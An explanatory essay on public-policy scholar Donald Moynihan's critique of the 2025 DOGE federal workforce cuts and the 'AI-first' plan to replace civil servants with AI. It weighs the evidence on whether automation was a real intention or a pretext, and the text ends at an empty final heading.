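# Donald Moynihan on replacing federal civil servants with AI systems

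## The "AI-first" plan for the federal government and the case for it

Donald Moynihan is a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan. He criticizes the idea, which gained ground in Washington in early 2025, that AI systems could take over much of the work of federal civil servants. According to the Ford School's *Don Moynihan* page, he studies administrative burdens, which are the forms, waits and confusing rules people face when dealing with government. He co-directs the Better Government Lab, which looks for technology and other ways to make the social safety net easier to reach, so he does not oppose software in public services. He also writes a newsletter called "Can We Still Govern?"

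### DOGE and the cuts of 2025

The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, was a White House team under Elon Musk, not a cabinet department. On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an order that turned the US Digital Service, an Obama-era unit of technologists, into the United States DOGE Service. Goldman (2025) reported that staff heard the following week that the agency they had joined "no longer exists".

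The first large cut was nominally voluntary. On 28 January, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sent a "deferred resignation" offer to staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, according to the timeline in Revolving Door Project's *Agency Breakdown General Services Administration* (2026). Workers across the government got the same offer. Those who accepted agreed to leave by the end of September, or by December if they could retire, and stayed on full pay until then. Three days after the offer, DOGE staff took over the GSA's headquarters. On 11 February, Trump directed agencies to work with DOGE on shrinking their workforces, Fortune (2025) reported, and layoffs and dismissals of recent hires followed. Musk left after about four months. By March 2026, DOGE had quietly dissolved and the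 administration was hiring again, according to a Washington Post story republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *After slashing federal jobs, Trump administration ramps up hiring* (2026).

Published figures for the size of the cut differ, partly because some count everyone who left and others subtract the people who joined. The clearest official account is *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), for which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, collected numbers from 22 large agencies. Nearly 378,000 people left those agencies during 2025 and about 127,000 joined. From December 2024 to January 2026, their combined workforce fell by nearly 256,000, or just over 11 percent. The fall ranged from about 1 percent at Homeland Security to over 45 percent at the Department of Education. OPM's *Workforce Changes* page gives a similar net fall of 258,108 between the inauguration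 and September 2026, with some Defense data missing. It also lists 141,084 people who took deferred resignation.

The figure of "over 270,000" comes from a different series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey-based estimate of federal payrolls, which includes the Postal Service. On that measure, federal employment fell from 3.015 million in January 2025 to 2.738 million in November, according to Washington Examiner's *Federal employment has fallen by 277,000 under Trump*. The first estimate of the drop was 271,000, which Gould (2025) called alarming in *Federal layoffs trigger a sharp slowdown in job growth*. This is also a net figure. Nextgov's *What DOGE taught us about AI and federal workers*, a commentary on the cuts, gives "over 270,000" as the number of employees who left. That appears to confuse the net drop with total departures, and it understates departures by about 100,000.

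Agencies have not tried to fill most of the empty posts, and few have been easy to fill. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reported an outside analysis of rehiring up to August 2026. OPM disputed the analysis, saying that about 85 percent of those who took the offer had not been replaced. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) found that overall departures had returned to their usual rate in 2026 and hiring was about a quarter below normal. But the Department of Veterans Affairs had hired six claims examiners, who decide disability claims, in a period when it would normally hire about 1,000. Outsiders may now find such shortfalls harder to check. *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* (Heckman, 2026) reported that OPM took two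 of its workforce dashboards offline at the start of December 2026 while it reviewed the data behind them.

### Where the "AI-first" claim comes from

The phrase "AI-first" became public after a staff meeting in early February 2025. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer, had just become head of Technology Transformation Services, the GSA's in-house technology arm. WIRED's *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff ‘AI-First’ Is the Future of Key Government* reported, based on accounts from people who were there, that Shedd described an "AI-first strategy", wanted the agency to work like a "startup software company", and thought software could do much of the government's work, particularly finance tasks.

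A recording of the meeting then surfaced. 404 Media's *Things Are Going to Get Intense* quotes Shedd talking about "AI coding agents", programs that would write software for many agencies, and about larger-scale automation. *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025) published a transcript that includes his remarks most relevant to jobs. As the government shrinks, Shedd says, "there's still a ton of programs that need to exist", and he calls this a "huge opportunity for technology and automation to come in full force". He takes the cuts as given and presents automation as the way to keep the programmes running with fewer people. This is a weaker claim than saying AI made the cuts possible, but a much stronger one than saying AI would help the staff who stayed.

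The Washington Post went further the same week. *In chaotic Washington blitz, Elon Musk's ultimate goal becomes clear*, by Stein, Dwoskin and colleagues, quoted an unnamed US official who was watching DOGE closely: "The end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines." The article does not present the official as a member of DOGE. It also cited one person who said DOGE staff were telling GSA managers of a plan to automate a majority of jobs. The report is valuable evidence of what people around DOGE were hearing, but it is thin support for the claim that DOGE had a worked-out plan, and a great deal of later commentary relies on that one quotation.

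Later that month, Axios' *DOGE's "AI-first" strategy courts disaster* reported that no one at DOGE had publicly discussed using AI to replace the employees just dismissed. The White House did not comment.

The most specific numbers came from someone outside the government, Anthony Jancso, who ran a government technology start-up called AccelerateX and had recruited for DOGE before the inauguration. In April 2025 he posted a job advertisement in a Slack group for former employees of Palantir, the data analytics company. Haskins and Elliott, who saw the post, describe it in *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents Across*. Jancso wanted people for a "DOGE orthogonal" project to put AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, into live federal work. He claimed that he had identified over 300 roles with "almost full-process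 standardization" and that the project would free at least 70,000 full-time-equivalent workers for "higher-impact work" within a year. That is about 230 workers per role, so he presumably meant large groups of people doing nearly identical jobs.

The post is ostensibly about redeploying workers, but its readers did not take it that way. Several answered with clown emojis, and one wrote that DOGE showed no interest in finding anyone higher-impact work. It is also unclear whom the recruits would have worked for, so the 70,000 figure is an entrepreneur's estimate rather than an agency's target. Oren Etzioni, an AI entrepreneur whom Haskins and Elliott interviewed, thought the number impossible "unless you're using funny math", though he was judging the unreliable agents of spring 2025. He also said that agents take over tasks, and usually only some of the tasks in a job, a point that depends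 less on the date. A federal employee who knew about contracting added that procedures differ so much between agencies that one agent would not fit them all.

Scott Kupor, who came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and became director of OPM in July 2025, used similar language with a different meaning. That month he told Talcott (2025), in *Q&A*, that one of his main aims was to work out what the workforce would look like "in an AI-first world". Asked whether this meant fewer jobs, he said that "the goal is not to eliminate jobs" and that AI would not end up running all government services without people. In September he was even more guarded, saying in the interview published as Axios' *Trump's OPM director* (2025) that it was "too early to know" whether AI would reduce the number of federal workers and that the government was "still crawling, just getting ChatGPT on government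 laptops". By then he expected the workforce to end the year at about 2.1 million, down about an eighth from 2.4 million, but he did not claim that AI would make up for the lost staff.

### The case for automating government work

Much office work in government consists of reading text, checking it against a rule and writing more text. Kupor gave the example of rulemaking, in which agencies must consider public comments on a proposed rule. He described staff reading 40,000 comments by hand, which he called "a total waste of time" when AI is very good at summarising. He wanted the summary to be a starting point, with people taking over from there. Dmitry Shevelenko, an executive at the AI search company Perplexity, made a similar argument to Axios about looking for waste. He said AI could do "80% of that initial work faster" and people would check the results, but he ruled out letting autonomous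 AI make spending decisions.

Agencies are also slow, and the delays hurt people. A veteran waiting on a disability decision gains nothing from knowing that a human will eventually write it. Schneier and Sanders (2025) opposed Musk's project, but in *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans* they list faster processing of routine applications and shorter backlogs among the good uses of AI in government. They also point out that the Biden administration had already disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications, including tools for assessing disaster damage and spotting fraudulent medical billing. They see replacing civil servants with AI agents as the new and dangerous part of the plan.

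*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) presents the most developed version of the argument. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that perform at or above the level of the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and it urges governments to plan for something close to AGI within a decade. Agents might then do "many (if not most)" of the tasks that people now do at a screen, which would in effect give managers a much larger supply of "cognitive labour". When claims surge, an agency needs months to recruit and train examiners, but it can run more copies of a program the same afternoon, which no hiring reform could match. Models also tend to give better answers with more computing time, so an agency could give hard cases more of it.

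Their deeper worry is about the balance of power between state and society. They borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea of a "narrow corridor" in which free societies survive, where the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain it. AI could push a country out on either side. A government that uses it for surveillance drifts towards a "despotic Leviathan". But if companies and private groups gain these capabilities and the state does not, the result may be an "absent Leviathan", a government too weak to enforce its rules or deliver what it promises, which people gradually stop regarding as legitimate. If that is right, keeping AI out of government is risky too. An agency that holds off for years may also end up adopting AI in a hurry after some public failure, with less time to test it.

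Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits may not come soon. High benchmark scores do not directly produce working services, because old computer systems, untrained staff and unsuitable procedures get in the way. They cite a field evaluation of a model that identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was still slow and inconsistent in acting because it had no clear process for handling the flags, a problem that a better model would not have fixed.

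### Automating first or dismissing first

None of these arguments is a case for dismissing people before the software works. Those who defended cutting first made a separate case, mostly without reference to AI. Musk's allies spoke of zero-based budgeting, in which an organisation takes all spending to zero and then adds back what it can justify. Avik Roy, who runs a free-market think tank, told Stein and colleagues that the state of the public finances partly justified such aggressive measures. Kupor told Axios that federal employment law makes targeted reductions very difficult, and that DOGE therefore had to come up with the resignation offer.

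Shedd came closest to joining the two cases. With fewer staff and the same programmes, he told his team, "the demand for technical services is going to go through the roof". This argument has some merit, because an office with enough people to do a job the old way has little reason to redesign it. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) also describes agencies where some processes were off limits to technologists and nobody would explain why.

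A resignation offer selects people by their willingness to leave, not by whether software can do their work, so the vacated jobs would match the automatable ones only by luck. The later dismissals also put recent hires with AI skills at particular risk. The Brookings analysis found that about a quarter of federal job listings asking for AI skills dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people who filled them were still on probation, and easy to fire, when the dismissals began. The GSA also closed 18F, its digital services team. Employees who might have welcomed the new tools now had reason to see them as a threat to their jobs. In March 2026, Kupor told the Washington Post, "We probably have some skills that we now need to hire back."

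Moynihan had made a similar distinction in February 2025, as the cuts were starting. He told Axios that AI would "undoubtedly be used in government" over time, but that broad rollouts without extensive testing were "a recipe for disaster", and that he had "little trust" that DOGE would do the testing.

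## What Moynihan says experienced civil servants supply

Moynihan made his case across newsletter posts, interviews and a public forum, and most of it concerns government staff rather than AI. His overall argument is roughly that long-serving staff know things about their agencies that a newcomer cannot pick up quickly, and that software taking over some of their work needs careful testing before anyone relies on it. He also argues that neither expertise nor testing helps much if the people in charge ignore the law and start from false beliefs about what government does.

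### Knowledge that takes years to build

At a May 2025 forum, transcribed as Brookings' *The Future of Public Service* (2025), Moynihan said that if employees who spent five or ten years becoming experts walk out, the person an agency hires four years later "is not going to have that institutional knowledge, memory or expertise". He was disagreeing with Elaine Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's "reinventing government" effort. She had just said that everything DOGE had done was reversible, because it rested on executive orders that the next president could undo.

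He was talking about human successors, but his argument applies fairly directly to software. An AI system that arrives after the expert has gone starts from whatever the agency wrote down, and nobody is left to say which parts are out of date. Kamarck gave an example of how quickly losing experts can hurt an agency. DOGE cut Agriculture Department staff who turned out to be working on bird flu. The department then tried to get them back, but it could not find some of them, and others had already taken the resignation offer.

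In *Trauma, Not Dignity*, Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh (2026) point out that about one in six federal employees left in 2025, and that federal jobs often depend on very specific expertise. They also predict, from basic economic theory rather than measurement, that the people surest of finding another job are the most likely to accept a resignation offer. They cite firmer figures on age. Between 2024 and 2026 the share of employees over 50 fell from 40 to 35.7 percent, while the share under 30 fell from 8.9 to 7.9 percent, partly because DOGE fired recent hires. Many of the older employees could have retired soon anyway, but agencies still lost experienced people and some of those who would have learned from them.

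### What civic tech learned slowly

Moynihan also thinks that changing anything inside an agency takes its own kind of expertise, separate from knowledge of the agency's subject. His evidence comes from civic tech, the movement of technologists and designers who joined government to improve its digital services. His newsletter post *What DOGE gets wrong about tech and government*, written as Musk was leaving DOGE, draws on interviews with leaders of the movement that were conducted before DOGE existed.

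Early civic technologists expected to improve government mainly by making code and data open. A team would build a tool for one city and publish the code, and other cities would use it. Open data would let outsiders see what was going wrong. This suited volunteers because none of it required taking a government job. One leader told Moynihan that the "reuse theory really didn't work as well as people hoped". His explanation is that agency employees want something that works within the constraints of their jobs, rather than code or data, and that somebody has to stay to adapt it and fix it when users complain.

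So the movement began working inside government, where it made a second mistake. Another leader recalled the early assumption that strong engineers would "magically solve problems" that career staff had worked on for decades. The engineers often failed to see why existing processes worked as they did, and they had to learn the policy and build relationships with the people a change would affect. Moynihan concludes that working within government "is itself a skill", one that DOGE had no interest in acquiring in a few months.

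These recollections come from leaders of a movement that Moynihan plainly likes, and they do not measure how much the learning was worth. But the interviewees were describing their own errors, which makes their accounts easier to believe. After DOGE took power, Moynihan went back to civic tech leaders for an article in *Public Administration*. In *DOGE vs. Civic Tech*, which introduces that article, Moynihan (2026) notes that the "users" whom civic technologists try to serve can include the government employees who have to work with a new system. People who plan to replace those employees have little reason to consult them.

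### Lavingia at Veterans Affairs

Sahil Lavingia, the founder of the start-up Gumroad, joined the Department of Veterans Affairs as a DOGE recruit and described the experience to an interviewer, Ernie Smith. If half the government had taken the buyout, Lavingia said, "We'd just basically use software to plug holes." That was not happening, because he was surrounded by people who loved their jobs. He found a lot of meetings and few decisions, but also an organisation that worked, and admitted that he "was hoping for more easy wins."

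Moynihan wrote that none of this was news to anyone who had studied or worked in government, and he agreed about the meetings. He gave Lavingia credit for changing his mind, which he had not seen any other DOGE official do. He took Lavingia's surprise as a sign of what the rest of DOGE believed and had never checked. DOGE fired Lavingia shortly after the interview appeared. Moynihan treats the interview as the reason, though the only evidence in his post is the timing.

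Lavingia, an engineer, was at Veterans Affairs only briefly, so his impression cannot show that the agency is efficient. It is better evidence that at least one DOGE recruit thought staff would leave first and software would then fill whatever gaps they left. Lavingia had also been publishing his code, including a script that used OpenAI's models to check agency communications for references to pronouns or diversity officers. Moynihan remarks that Lavingia probably did not know that 18F, which has since been closed, had pioneered open-source coding in the federal government.

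### The Social Security phone checks

Moynihan's most concrete example of ignored knowledge does not involve AI. In spring 2025, Musk told a rally in Wisconsin that 40 percent of calls to Social Security came from fraudsters trying to divert pensioners' payments. Vice President JD Vance repeated the figure on television.

In *As Savings Disappear, Social Security is Also Under Threat*, Moynihan explains the origin of Musk's claim that 40 percent of calls to the Social Security Administration were fraudulent. The agency had said that 40 percent of direct-deposit fraud came through phone calls. No estimate existed of the share of calls that were fraudulent. The agency receives 50 to 60 million calls a year, so Musk's claim implied at least 20 million attempted frauds. A New York Times calculation that Moynihan quotes put direct-deposit fraud by phone at roughly $40 million, less than 0.003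 percent of the $1.5 trillion in benefits.

In March, the agency announced that people could no longer use the phone for anything that required proof of identity, such as applying for benefits or changing a bank account. The administration dropped that plan after a public outcry, but extra fraud checks on phone calls did take effect. Moynihan, citing reporting by Natalie Alms, writes that the checks found two probable frauds in 110,000 calls, or 0.0018 percent. If Musk had been right, there would have been about 44,000. Moynihan adds that the checks slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25 percent.

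The figure of two includes only the cases that the checks caught. Some fraudsters may have got past the checks, and others may have stopped phoning once they heard about them. But it is hard to believe that either effect could hide a gap of 22,000 to one.

Staff could have told DOGE all this. Moynihan quotes a former senior official who said that employees "knew there was no fraud" and kept quiet "because they were afraid to lose their jobs". The man DOGE had picked to run the agency did speak up about the numbers, and DOGE ignored him. An agency benefits from what experienced employees know only if they can safely contradict their bosses, and mass dismissals make that harder for the people who remain.

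### Testing, and who does it

Moynihan told Axios that broad rollouts of AI needed extensive testing. He said he had seen too many cases in which algorithms produced systematic errors and discrimination because nobody had properly understood their limits beforehand.

An outage at Social Security soon illustrated this on a small scale, with ordinary software. The Trump team expanded an identity check run through a credit-reporting agency and moved it earlier in the claims process, which sent many more people through it. According to Washington Post reporting that Moynihan quotes, technology staff had not tested the system with a high volume of users, and the portal that handles log-ins for many applications went down. The outage was obvious, but a system that wrongly turned away one applicant in fifty would keep running, and somebody who knew what a correct decision looked like would have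 to notice the errors.

### Ignored laws and false assumptions

In the post on civic tech, Moynihan wrote that the problem "is a governance one", not a fault of the technology. The public and private sectors already use data sharing and AI, but he wrote that DOGE was ignoring laws that limit how agencies use personal data, above all the Privacy Act of 1974. New laws would not help against people who ignore existing ones. At the Brookings forum, he said the Privacy Act "badly needs to be updated" so that agencies can share data, and he worried that DOGE's conduct had made data sharing so toxic that a later administration would restrict it further.

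In *Blockers and Grifters*, Moynihan (2026) retells an episode at the IRS from a book by Michael Lewis. A DOGE engineer wanted access to taxpayer data but at first refused the required training. He eventually gave in, but played on his phone while an employee warned him that the IRS works under a privacy law that covers no other agency, and that he could go to jail for breaking it. A senior IRS official later quit rather than take part in what Moynihan calls the illegal sharing of immigrants' tax data.

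He also argued that DOGE's mistakes about fraud should be "a huge red flag" about the assumptions that would go into its AI systems. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a program screens 110,000 calls, catches every fraud and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest callers. If 40 percent of calls are fraudulent, it flags about 44,660 people, and nearly 99 percent of them are guilty. A designer who believed the 40 percent figure might reasonably let the program block payments by itself. If only two calls are fraudulent, the same program flags about 1,100 people, and all but two are innocent. The program is equally accurate in both cases, but the base rate, the share of calls that are fraudulent, is different. The agency's staff were right about the base rate, and DOGE was wrong.

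Most of this argument is about particular people. It would not rule out a good deal of automation at a law-abiding agency that tested its tools and listened to its staff. Other writers' objections would still apply to such an agency. In *Government is a messy job*, Monge (2026) argues that officials not only process information but also settle conflicts between interests and answer for their decisions. He expects fewer public jobs to disappear than headlines suggest, but he expects the rest to change a lot. In *AI as Social Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi likewise deny that even artificial general intelligence holds out the promise of a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

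### How much of the knowledge is tacit

Moynihan describes what experienced staff know as "expertise" and "institutional knowledge". These terms are broader than "tacit knowledge", the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle or recognise a face. The difference matters for AI because an agency can give a program anything that someone can write down.

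Moynihan's most vivid cases involve knowledge that is easy to state, not tacit knowledge. Social Security employees could have said what they knew in one sentence, and the IRS employee did say it. A language model with the right documents could probably have corrected the 40 percent figure too, and DOGE could have ignored the model just as easily. Moynihan observes that there is more information about government programmes than anyone can ever read, which is, if anything, a reason to want software that reads quickly.

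The lessons of civic tech come closer to Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. People seem to learn whom to persuade and when to stop pushing mostly by doing it. But at least some of this can be written down, since civic technologists have written books and guides on how to "hack your bureaucracy".

A lot of knowledge falls between these. People could explain it but never have, because whoever needed it could ask a colleague. Hasty departures probably do the most avoidable damage here. An agency that planned to automate a job would want the people leaving it to spend their last months recording exceptions and workarounds. The resignation programme put them on leave instead, which Moynihan and colleagues say cost over $10 billion.

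### When experience protects bad processes

Long service can also teach people to put up with things they should change. Moynihan quotes this complaint from Mikey Dickerson, the first administrator of the US Digital Service, who thought DOGE's failure was entirely predictable but that career staff had no cause to gloat. Dickerson said government has "a real learned helplessness problem" and that career staff "usually don't even move the obstacles that are movable." For that reason, he said, it needs outsiders who do not know what is "impossible".

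Moynihan does not dispute the remark, and he has conceded much of the point elsewhere. Selker (2026), in *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation*, reports a discussion in which Moynihan complained of "the increase in rules and procedures that limit our ability to get things done". Jennifer Pahlka, a leading figure in civic tech, went further at the same event, saying many civil servants had told her they would have welcomed a little of DOGE's chainsaw for the rules that kept them from serving the public, but "we didn't get it". She also described a state with over 7,000 pages of active regulations on unemployment insurance.

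That example complicates the case for valuing institutional knowledge, because an employee who has mastered 7,000 pages is indispensable only as long as those pages exist. Pahlka (2024) had made a similar point to a Senate committee about how government buys technology. Government had become expert in procurement rules as intricate as the inside of an AI model. She said it can clearly develop specialised skills, but "We just picked the wrong ones."

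In his post on Lewis's book, Moynihan answers that blocking is sometimes good. That is true of the IRS official, whose objection was based on a statute, but his answer gives no way to tell her from a colleague who is defending a habit. Usually someone has to ask why the rule is there, and the person most likely to know is the one defending it. So Dickerson's complaint is a good reason to bring in newcomers with enough authority to overrule career staff, but not to remove those staff before the newcomers can ask them about the rules.

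Moynihan's latest proposal moves closer to Dickerson's position. In *The Department of Now*, published on 1 December, Moynihan (2026) says that the lesson of DOGE "cannot be" to dismiss technology. He wants a new department, answerable to Congress, that would build digital services and oversee contractors. He writes that the US Digital Service and 18F did good work, but that people who worked in and around them have consistently told him that they lacked the power to modernise government services. He wants the new department's technologists to have that power and to be committed to public service.

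## Whether AI replacement was a plan or a justification for the cuts

Critics of the 2025 cuts mostly agree that people left before any software was ready to do their work, but they disagree about why. Some think AI was a cover story for cuts the administration wanted anyway. Others think people around DOGE expected AI to take over, or that DOGE meant to automate the work but never figured out how. AI has improved since then, which makes the expectations of DOGE's allies look less foolish if they were just too early, but is irrelevant if AI was only an excuse.

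### AI as a cover story

About three weeks after the inauguration, Salvaggio, a media artist and researcher, argued that AI was a cover story for the cuts, calling it "a technology for manufacturing excuses". In his account, an official who wants to eliminate a workforce or a regulator can say that AI will do the job, and people then argue about how well the AI would work instead of whether to eliminate the workforce or regulator. The AI only has to look like "a plausible competitor to human decision-making" for long enough to get the staff out. The staff take their knowledge with them, and whoever writes the chatbot's instructions can then steer the agency. If the system fails, its builders still gain, because only they can repair it.

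Ben Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan and has a courtesy appointment at Moynihan's school, takes a similar view. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Following DOGE, US States Pursue 'Efficiency' Initiatives*, he said that AI and efficiency "were a pretense for just an incredibly aggressive austerity program". His main example was a program, written in a single day, that DOGE used at Veterans Affairs to pick contracts to cancel. Green thought it did a terrible job, but it sped up the cancellations and gave officials "a little bit of cover", first as a justification and later as an excuse if something went wrong.

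One problem with reading AI replacement as an excuse is that an excuse has to be offered to somebody, and DOGE's public case for the cuts was about fraud, waste and debt. Shedd's "AI-first" remarks became public only through leaks. A resignation offer can also reduce staff whether or not anyone believes chatbots can replace them. Green's example is stronger evidence than Salvaggio's forecast because DOGE used the program on real contracts, but it shows that AI helped make cuts, not that AI was the stated reason for them.

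AI may have mattered more as a justification inside agencies. WIRED's *DOGE Has Deployed Its GSAi Custom Chatbot for 1,500 Federal Workers* quoted an unnamed AI expert who wondered whether giving everyone AI "legitimizes more layoffs". The expert was outside the government and was guessing at the strategy.

John Skiles Skinner, who helped build the tool that became GSAi before DOGE fired him, wrote in *On GSAi* (Skinner, 2025) that the new team had not written a line of the tool's code and that "they don't want to replace us at all". He suspected that they wanted AI mainly to take people out of decisions about contracts, though he said they might just be incompetent. But his account of the launch suggests real enthusiasm for the tool. The head of the GSA kept saying "this is incredible" while GSAi produced a web page that did not comply with federal law, and Skinner thought the presenters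 treated the tool as "pure magic".

### Belief that AGI was close

The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* that speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI) helped inspire DOGE. Many people who write about AGI and government think a bureaucracy exists to carry out the leader's programme, and that its main flaw is officials who delay or resist. Anyone who believes this and expects AGI soon will see AI as an obedient replacement for officials. Farrell contrasts these writers with reformers who want to free civil servants from excessive rules so that they can respond better to the public. The two groups are easy to confuse because both complain about bureaucracy and like technology.

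The best evidence for his argument comes from a conversation shortly after the 2024 election, when either Farrell or his co-author Cosma Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it was a non-issue, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. This is the view of one unnamed person who was close to DOGE but not in it. But it would explain why someone who sincerely expected AI to replace civil servants might fire them before the software existed, because a gap of a year or two would seem tolerable.

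Farrell calls AI speculation "only one justification" for the cuts and says he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, who runs the White House budget office, had been reading online manifestos about it. A belief in AGI might explain the actions of some people in Musk's circle, but it explains little about Vought, who had wanted a smaller workforce long before Musk arrived. OPB's *The DOGE mindset is still central to the Trump administration's agenda* (2025) describes agencies hiring back hundreds of people by September 2025 after DOGE had ordered them to fire staff. The next month, during a government shutdown, Vought's office tried to lay off more.

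### An intention to automate without a design

Most of the current and former DOGE employees Jennifer Pahlka interviewed told her they had joined to write code. In *What DOGE Didn't Do*, Pahlka (2025) concluded that software "was supposed to replace people, but the people are gone without the software". A few teams had gained staff and were replacing poor contractors with their own programs, which she thought wise and overdue. Most teams had just lost their contracts. Her explanation is that building software in government is very hard, partly because it can take months to get permission to launch a website. DOGE had the political backing to make this easier but "decided not to bother" when it discovered the problem.

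She saw the same mistake in the Clinton-era effort to reinvent government. John Kamensky, who worked on it, recalled that reformers had hoped to simplify hiring and purchasing rules so that agencies would need fewer people. Congress "ate dessert first" by cutting staff without simplifying the rules. Much of the work then moved to contractors.

DOGE's treatment of technologists is also evidence against a worked-out plan. An administration that meant to automate federal work would need engineers who knew how agencies operate. The GSA closed 18F, an in-house consultancy of such people set up in 2014. At the IRS, technologists had built Direct File, a free tool for filing federal taxes online. Moynihan told the Brookings forum that it had worked "incredibly well" for two years and had cost less than a contractor's version would have. He said DOGE had "basically killed" it and broken up the team.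 Government employees had written Direct File themselves, and Pahlka understood DOGE to want more working software built that way.

People hired for their AI skills were no safer, since many were still on probation. According to Brookings, federal agencies sought AI skills in 318 technical job listings in 2024, about 9 percent of the total, compared with none in 2016. The Biden administration had planned to hire hundreds more people with AI or related skills. Brookings calls the loss of these workers inadvertent, which seems right, since the Trump administration dismissed the people it was legally easiest to dismiss, without considering which skills to keep. It later began recruiting technologists for fixed terms through the US Tech Force.

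Some of the other dismissals had no plausible connection to automation. In February 2025 the Energy Department fired 350 people from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which helps look after nuclear weapons, and it seems unlikely that anyone expected a chatbot to take over their work. About 1,800 federal employees there oversee more than 55,000 contract workers. Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* describes the backlash to the firings as immediate.

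*DOGE “cut muscle, not fat”; 26K experts rehired after brutal cuts* reports Elaine Kamarck's count of about 26,000 rehired staff. Roughly half seem to have returned because courts required it, which is stronger evidence about the legality of the dismissals than about whether agencies missed the staff. The government moved to rehire about a quarter, some 6,500 people, before a court could rule. Kamarck took this as "a tacit admission" that the firings had put important missions at risk. The total is small compared with the nearly 378,000 departures in 2025, but many of those people had retired or taken the resignation offer, and agencies could not simply call them back.

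The missing software fits both a cover story and a failed intention, so the recruiting is better evidence. DOGE hired programmers, Shedd told his technologists that they were "key and critical" to the automation he had in mind, and Haskins and Elliott reported that Jancso was looking for people to build his AI agents. An excuse would not have required hiring engineers, so the evidence best fits the view that DOGE's technologists intended to automate the work but had no design for it. Vought, however, seems to have wanted the cuts whether or not the software came.

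### Where Moynihan stands

In Moynihan's account, DOGE's contempt for government produces both the cuts and the AI, and neither is a cover for the other. In his post on civic tech, he writes that DOGE mostly thinks government is "irredeemably broken, wasteful and fraudulent". Someone who believes that will want to shrink it, contract out what is left and build AI that "cuts the humans out of the process". This explanation is closer to Farrell's than to Salvaggio's, although Moynihan stresses a false belief about government, while Farrell stresses one about AI.

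The word "pretext" appears in Moynihan's newsletter, in the post about the Social Security phone checks: "These false claims of fraud are a pretext for 'reform'". Pamela Herd was probably a co-author of that post, since it refers to "our book on administrative burdens", which she and Moynihan wrote together. The quoted sentence is about fraud, not AI. Green called AI a pretext. Moynihan does not do so in either post, though a reader might infer that he agrees because the fraud claims and the AI projects accompanied the same cuts.

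Moynihan had also hoped for something better from DOGE. He predicted before the inauguration that it would be a disaster, but says he felt "real ambivalence" about the warning. When the Washington Post asked him for a best case, he imagined new talent from Silicon Valley using Musk's visibility and momentum to fix the government's digital services. At the Brookings forum, he said Musk had started with bipartisan goodwill. He blames the failure on "ideological blindspots" rather than a lack of talent.

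### The arithmetic of savings

If DOGE mainly wanted to save money, cutting staff was a poor way to do it. Moynihan told the forum that cutting 25 percent of federal employees would save only 1 percent of annual federal spending. Reason's *DOGE Can Succeed by Scaling Back Its Ambitions* gives figures that support his estimate. Full-time permanent civilian staff cost about $300 billion a year in pay and benefits, so removing a quarter of them would save about $75 billion, or 1.1 percent of roughly $7 trillion in spending. At the same average cost, the actual cut of about 11 percent would save around $33 billion, or less than half a percent of spending.

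Most federal money goes on benefits, health care, defence and contracts. Cato Institute's *DOGE Cut Jobs, Not Spending. Here's Why* (2025) found that federal spending rose by $248 billion while 271,000 jobs disappeared, because benefit programmes keep paying out unless Congress changes them. Fortune's *'No, we didn't'* (2026) reports a deposition in which a DOGE staff member admitted that the group failed to reduce the deficit.

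Some of the cuts could cost far more than they save. Moynihan cited a Yale Budget Lab estimate that the full set of proposed IRS cuts could reduce revenue by $2.4 trillion over ten years. That is $240 billion a year, more than three times the $75 billion saving from dismissing a quarter of all federal employees. A loss that large presumably depends on many people paying less tax once they expect fewer audits, which is hard to predict, but even a third of it would cancel that saving.

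Moynihan concluded that there was "no real business case" for such cuts. This weakens the official explanation but doesn't establish the real one, because people who misunderstand a budget can sincerely cut the wrong part of it. Musk had promised to save $2 trillion, which Kamarck pointed out was more than the entire discretionary budget, the part that Congress votes on each year. Someone who thought he could save that much might well have believed that the savings were in the payroll. Moynihan blames "very strong prior assumptions about the lack of value inherent in public work". Green's word "austerity" also fits the figures poorly, since the government cut its staff while its spending kept rising.

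### Cuts as a reason for automation

By 2026, some officials were citing the staff shortage as a reason to use more AI. *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* (2026) reports that in April the GSA announced a plan to automate 1 million work hours a year, after cutting nearly 40 percent of its staff since October 2024. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the plan covers the equivalent of about 500 jobs. The GSA had roughly 12,000 employees before the cuts, so it lost nearly 5,000. Even if the plan succeeds completely and all the automated work is work the departed staff used to do, it would replace about a tenth of the lost labour.

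Shedd had described the same order, with cuts first and automation afterwards. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) shares the administration's complaints about bureaucracy and also puts automation last. It says the administration chose to shrink the bureaucracy, speed it up "and, increasingly, automate it".

The staff shortage also affects how agencies can use AI tools. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026), an Agriculture Department technology official says the department has too few staff left to keep having a person check what its AI systems produce. Salvaggio had expected officials to exaggerate AI's abilities so they could get rid of staff, but at Agriculture the staff left first.

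## How AI tools have done federal work, and what stronger models change

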